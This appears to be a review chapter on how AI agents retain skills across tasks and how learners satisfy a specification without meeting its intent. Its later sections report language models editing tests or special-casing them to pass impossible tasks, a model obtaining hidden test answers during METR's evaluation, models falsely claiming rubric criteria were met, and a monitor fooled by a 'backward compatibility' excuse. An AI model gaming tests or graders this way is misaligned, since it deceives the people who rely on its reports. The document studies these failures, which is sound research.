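A program can call other programs, so an agent that writes code can save each success and use it again. Suppose the robot's library contains this function from the key-and-door task:

```python
def deliver(item, place):
    fetch(item, avoid="water")
    go_to(place, avoid="water")
```

For coffee deliveries, the agent only has to write `deliver("coffee", "office")`. Adding this line to the library leaves the original function unchanged, so the robot's performance on the key task can't get worse.

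The best-known early example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023. GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a program for it and revised the program after errors. The system saved each working program with a description and retrieved it when a later task had a similar description, all without changing GPT-4's weights. Anthropic's Agent Skills, from 2025, apply a related idea to everyday computer work. Each skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that a model opens when it is relevant to a task.

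The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes this as the difference between internal and external knowledge. Internal knowledge is in the model's weights, so adding to it requires training, which can damage what the model has already learned. External knowledge is in documents or tools that the model consults, so adding to it doesn't change the weights. People can also read a stored program, delete it or copy it to another agent.

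An agent that stores skills as programs in a code library can still lose them. It may fail to find the right program because a new request uses different words. A change to a shared function can also break old tasks. If someone removes `avoid="water"` from `deliver` because the office has no puddles, the robot will no longer avoid water when it carries the key to the door. Unlike a change in a network's weights, this edit is easy to trace, and rerunning the old `passes` check would catch the problem. The library also protects only the code, so if `fetch` is a neural network and someone retrains it for coffee cups, it may forget how to pick up keys.

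### Learning a series of tasks from instructions

Yin, Li and Xiong (2022), in *ConTinTin*, studied a language model that learns a series of tasks from written instructions instead of large sets of labelled examples. They used 61 tasks, such as writing questions about a text or classifying it. They first trained the model, BART-base, on five of the tasks with labelled examples. It then learned the others one at a time from instructions that gave a definition of the task, things to avoid and usually a few worked examples.

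InstructionSpeak, a method from Yin and colleagues, adds two steps to ordinary training. Before learning a new task, the model trains again on the instructions for earlier ones, at a low learning rate. This takes little storage, since each instruction is about as long as a couple of labelled examples. The model also trains on the wrong answers given in the instructions as examples to avoid, treating them as correct, before it trains on the right ones. This works because many of the wrong answers are nearly right and break only a rule about format. Yin and colleagues had first tried making the wrong answers less likely, but performance got worse, probably because wrong answers share many words with right ones.

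The table shows average changes, in points, in a score out of 100 that measures how closely the output matches a reference answer. Forward transfer here is the gain from learning 40 more tasks before the one being tested. LAMOL is an earlier method in which the model generates practice examples of its old tasks.

| Method | Forward transfer, 40 tasks | Backward transfer, 10 tasks | Backward transfer, 40 tasks |
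|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.4 | 0.0 | −9.5 |
| LAMOL | 0.0 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| InstructionSpeak | 4.4 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| Without rereading old instructions | 3.0 | −2.8 | 3.5 |
| Without training on wrong answers | 1.8 | 3.4 | 8.9 |

With ordinary training, the model lost 9.5 points on a task after learning 40 others. With InstructionSpeak it gained 12.3 points, and most of that gain disappeared when it did not reread the old instructions. The standard deviations were between 8 and 20 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

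The averages also hide a severe case of forgetting. In a separate test with six task categories, Yin and colleagues compared InstructionSpeak's score on a category when that category came last in the series with its score when the category came first, followed by the other five.

| Category | Learned last | Learned first |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 71.0 | 7.5 |
| Making a small change to a text | 90.4 | 88.1 |
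| Writing questions | 51.3 | 53.0 |

The model had the classification instructions both times, including when it scored 7.5. Yin and colleagues suspect that classification depends heavily on knowing which labels are allowed, and that training on other kinds of task interferes with that knowledge. A clear specification evidently can't preserve a skill if later training changes the weights that skill depends on. BART-base is very small by today's standards, though, and a current model might forget much less.

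Developers face the same problem when they continue to train a large model. Zheng and colleagues give the example of companies that retrain models on financial text, which makes the models better at finance but can weaken their general knowledge. Their survey groups the remedies into four types. Replay mixes in old examples or imitations of them, as LAMOL does, and rereading old instructions works in much the same way. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Other methods add small new modules for each task and leave the original weights unchanged. In distillation, the new model also trains to match the old one's outputs.

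Researchers have also used task descriptions for series of robot tasks. Yin and colleagues cite 2020 work by Rostami, Isele and Eaton in which a description helps a robot controller handle a new task without practice. But every earlier task came with a large set of training data, so the descriptions supplemented the data rather than replacing it.

### Teaching through dialogue

In interactive task learning, a person teaches an agent a new task in conversation, usually while both can see the situation. Suppose someone tells a robot to "close up the office". The robot doesn't know the phrase, so it asks what to do first. The person tells it to switch off the lights and lock the door, and the robot stores these steps as the meaning of "close up". The next day, the person can say "water the plants, then close up" and only have to explain how to water the plants.

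The specification therefore grows with the robot's skills, and a task that took five minutes to explain can later be requested in a single phrase. LTLTalk works this way by adding the user's wording to its grammar. Yin and colleagues describe an earlier example, a 2014 system by Goldwasser and Roth that learned the rules of solitaire from short sentences, such as one that lets the player put a top card into an empty free cell. The system translated each sentence into a logical expression that a program could execute.

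Both systems take language as input and store the result in a formal notation, so later lessons can add new definitions without changing the old ones, much as in a code library. But misunderstandings are stored too, and they last until someone corrects them. If the robot took "lock the door" to mean only the front door, every task that includes "close up" will leave the back door unlocked until someone notices. The person can correct this through dialogue, but only if they see the result or the robot repeats back what it has understood.

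### Is it the form or the storage?

In these studies, agents may forget tasks specified in English more than tasks specified in logic because of where the systems store what they learn, rather than because of the form of specification. LPOPL and LSRM keep separate values for each formula, so learning a new task leaves the old values intact or even improves them. The model in *ConTinTin* uses one set of weights for all tasks. A single network that takes formulas as input, such as LTL2Action, could forget in the same way if it trained on one group of formulas and then on another. A language model with a separate module for each instruction might forget very little.

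None of these experiments keeps the learner the same and changes only the form of the specification. Yalcinkaya and colleagues did so when they compared automata with English, but their agents trained on all the tasks together. Their matched pairs of automata and sentences could be used to test continual learning. One could divide the tasks into ten groups, train the same network on each group in turn, once with automata and once with sentences, and test it on the earlier groups after every phase. Repeating both runs with a separate module for each group would show how much of the forgetting comes from shared weights.

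The result might well depend on the order of the tasks. If "go to token 2 while avoiding token 3" came in the first group and "go to token 3 while avoiding token 2" in the last, and the encoder gave the two sentences similar vectors, learning the second task could easily overwrite the first. The automaton vectors were further apart in the original study, so they should cause less interference, but the existing results don't show whether the difference would be large enough to matter.

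## What goes wrong when a learner satisfies the specification but not the intention?

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated task in a way its author did not intend. For example, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing game in which a boat circled in one place to collect points instead of finishing the race. The designer had used points as a measure of racing well, but the boat could earn points without racing well. A learner can do this without understanding what the designer wanted, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

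Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish this from a negative side effect, where the specification leaves out something that matters. A robot that dirties the new carpet while delivering the key has caused a side effect, but it has still done its task, which the boat never did.

### Rules that never apply

Suppose an office robot must respond to a call button, and its task is written in linear temporal logic (LTL) as G(request → F answered), meaning "every request is eventually answered." A robot that parks in front of the button satisfies this formula, because nobody can reach the button and so "request" is never true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

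Training could easily produce a robot that blocks the button, because such a robot never breaks the rule. An honest robot that answers each request with a probability of 0.9 answers five out of five with a probability of only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) describes a check for this problem. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. To test whether "F answered" matters in the rule G(request → F answered), or "every request is eventually answered", software replaces it with *false*. The rule becomes G(request → false), or "there is never a request". If the system satisfies this new rule, it can satisfy the original without answering anything. The check is this simple only when the part occurs once in the formula. For parts that occur several times, researchers have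 proposed different definitions of vacuity, which can give different results.

Gurfinkel and Chechik cite IBM researchers who found that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The researchers said that such passes always pointed to a real problem. But in *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that engineers in other studies did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. A rule about fire alarms, for instance, should hold vacuously on most days.

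A vacuous pass is more worrying when the learner can influence the condition, as the robot can by blocking the button. Adding F request to the formula would not fix this, because the robot could press the button itself once, answer that request and then block the button. The designer could add a proposition *blocked* and require G ¬blocked, but this rules out only the trick the designer has thought of.

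### Code written for the tests

Code can pass a test suite by handling only the cases that the suite checks, so a pass doesn't normally show whether the code does the task as written. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests to contradict the written task. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a changed test might require 8 for [7, 2, 5]. In a second version, the suite requires both 7 and 8 for the same list. Correct code fails either way, so a model that passes must have violated the written task.

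For each version, they made 103 impossible tasks from programming-competition problems and 349 from real software projects. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The standard instructions told them to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. For three of the eight models, the table gives the share of tasks passed when the tests contradicted each other.

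| Setting | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems, looser instructions | 92% | over 85% | – |
| Competition problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% | – |
| Real projects, looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Real projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Real projects, strict instructions and an option to flag the task | 9% | 12% | much smaller drop |

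When one test was wrong, so that a model could pass only by cheating, GPT-5 passed 76% of the real-project tasks but only 2.9% of the competition problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating.

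The wording of the instructions made a large difference, especially on the competition problems. The loosest version told the model both to follow the written task and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed the tests was therefore following half of its instructions, so "cheating" is a slightly harsh word for it in that version, though not in the strict one.

Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tests as special cases. Claude models mostly edited the tests, so making the test files read-only helped most with Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

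### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

These models are from 2025, but the problem has continued. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated using the same basic agent software. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

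METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had tried. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

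METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Tests that reject correct work

A specification can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 problems from real software projects, each with hidden tests that decide whether a model's solution is accepted. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the full set).

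In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description left open. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the description, so a correct solution with a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what was described. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

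Tests that are too strict, because they require details missing from the task description, can reward a model for recalling the original solution from its training data rather than for skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the project's release notes.

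OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents with a human reviewer judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Some tasks had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

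The best models had passed 80.3% of these tasks, or about 587. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Correcting the flawed tests could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

### Principles that conflict or leave gaps

When a task is specified in a sentence, much depends on how strictly the learner interprets it. A robot told never to step in water might refuse to cross a freshly mopped floor and so never deliver the key, which most people would call too literal. It might instead interpret the rule too loosely and drive through a pool, because its wheels are waterproof and it assumes the rule was only there to protect them.

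Published principles such as OpenAI's Model Spec leave similar room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that forced a choice between them. For example, one user wants a paragraph without caveats telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

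Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. To measure disagreement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 6 and the other six score 3. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

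Models from different companies may give different answers just because the companies want different things. Comparing five OpenAI models was more useful because they are all supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it.

| Requests | All five answers comply | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
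| High disagreement among the five models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five very different answers to a request all break the rules, the rules may be flawed. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping would violate a safety principle and refusing would violate the principle "assume best intentions". No answer can satisfy both, so the specification would have to state which principle takes priority.

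A specification can leave gaps. In one case, a user in danger asked how to build a self-defence tool. Every model refused to explain how to make a weapon, but only some suggested safer alternatives, and the judges rated all the answers equally compliant. Training a model only to comply would not favour the more helpful answer.

The judges often disagreed too. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One request was for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established science was inaccurate. If judges like these supplied the training signal, the choice of judge would partly determine what the principles meant.

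The requests were designed to cause conflict, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though they say they chose the Model Spec because it was the only detailed public document of its kind at the time.

### Answers written for the grader

Rubrics break principles down into specific criteria, but models can still game them. Shan and Shao use the term "rubric exploitation" for responses that score well against the criteria but violate their spirit. In the bicarbonate example, a model could write that it has explained why the first dose is partial when it hasn't. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one model made such claims increasingly often during training. At step 600, all eight responses received full marks for 41.2% of questions, so the rubric scores could no longer be used to rank the responses to those questions.

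Mahmoud and colleagues compared two graders and found that the stronger one reduced the problem. They sorted 53,447 mistakes that the graders had made in a response's favour into three types: accepting partly met criteria (36%), giving credit for things the response never stated (35%), and accepting something related but not specific enough (29%). The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better grader of the same kind will make fewer mistakes without eliminating any type.

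It is hard to tell when a model starts exploiting its grader, because a real grader can have several biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the grader a known bias to see when the reward starts to diverge from real quality. They use this setup to study which biases a model easily discovers and to test an agent that searches training logs for the point where exploitation begins.

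Other researchers change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its responses to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training and could be combined with methods that act during training.

### Treating the reward as evidence

All these failures are worse if the learner treats the specification as the final word on what its author wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose inverse reward design, in which a robot treats its reward function as evidence of the designer's intention. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

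P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those environments, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward.

Suppose the designer tests the key-and-door robot on a floor with some water. Reaching the door earns 20 points and each step costs 1. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses two wet squares, while the dry route takes 10 steps. The designer can write a penalty of 5 per wet square or no penalty at all. With β = 0.5 and a robot that always takes the best route under the written reward, the calculation is:

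| What the designer really wants | V with the penalty | V without it | Probability of writing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wet square costs 5 | 10 | 4 | 95% |
| Wet squares cost nothing | 10 | 14 | 12% |

If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, finding the penalty in the code raises the probability that the designer cares about water to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or 89%.

The test floor had no carpet, so any carpet penalty would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot can therefore conclude that the absence of a carpet penalty is not evidence about whether carpet matters.

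Now put the robot on a floor where the direct route crosses two squares of carpet. It considers three equally likely possibilities for the value of each square:

| Route | Carpet costs 5 | Carpet is neutral | Carpet earns 5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 6 steps | 4 | 14 | 24 | 14 | 4 |
| Around the carpet, 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximised average reward would cross the carpet, just as it would with no uncertainty about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case, so it goes around the carpet. But this also makes it avoid everything else unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked.

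Inverse Reward Design tested its method on simulated maps with patches of lava that were absent from the training maps. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took its reward literally, even when the designer had provided no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Inference became harder for the other robot because it had to reason about behaviour planned from the labels, which are a non-linear function of the sensor readings.

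The experiments used small grids and rewards that were weighted sums of features. The method can fail if no reward under consideration is close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction on the form of the true reward but still needs a set of possible rewards with a probability for each.

### Asking questions and comparing forms

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected a robot to eventually use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. In the carpet example, one question would settle whether the longer route was necessary.

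*ImpossibleBench* provides some evidence that letting models ask for help can reduce gaming. GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they could stop and flag a faulty task for a person, and having this option reduced their performance on the original tasks relatively little. However, the option helps only if the model notices the fault, which is easier when two tests require different answers than when the specification lacks a rule, such as one about carpet.

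Another remedy is to use one form of specification to check another. Zhong and colleagues had language models review records of the agents' work for cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on competition problems but only 42% to 65% on real projects. In one case they missed, the agent had followed a faulty test and justified its code as preserving "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted this explanation, even though the code contradicted the written task.

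It may help to ask the grader for evidence that is harder to fake than an explanation. For its regrading, *OPD Before RL* required the grader to quote the part of the response that satisfied each criterion. A response that only claimed to have explained the partial dose would then get no credit for that criterion.

The same approach would expose the robot that blocks the call button. All its runs satisfy G(request → F answered), but a program that counts requests would return zero, and a person watching a video would see the robot blocking the button.
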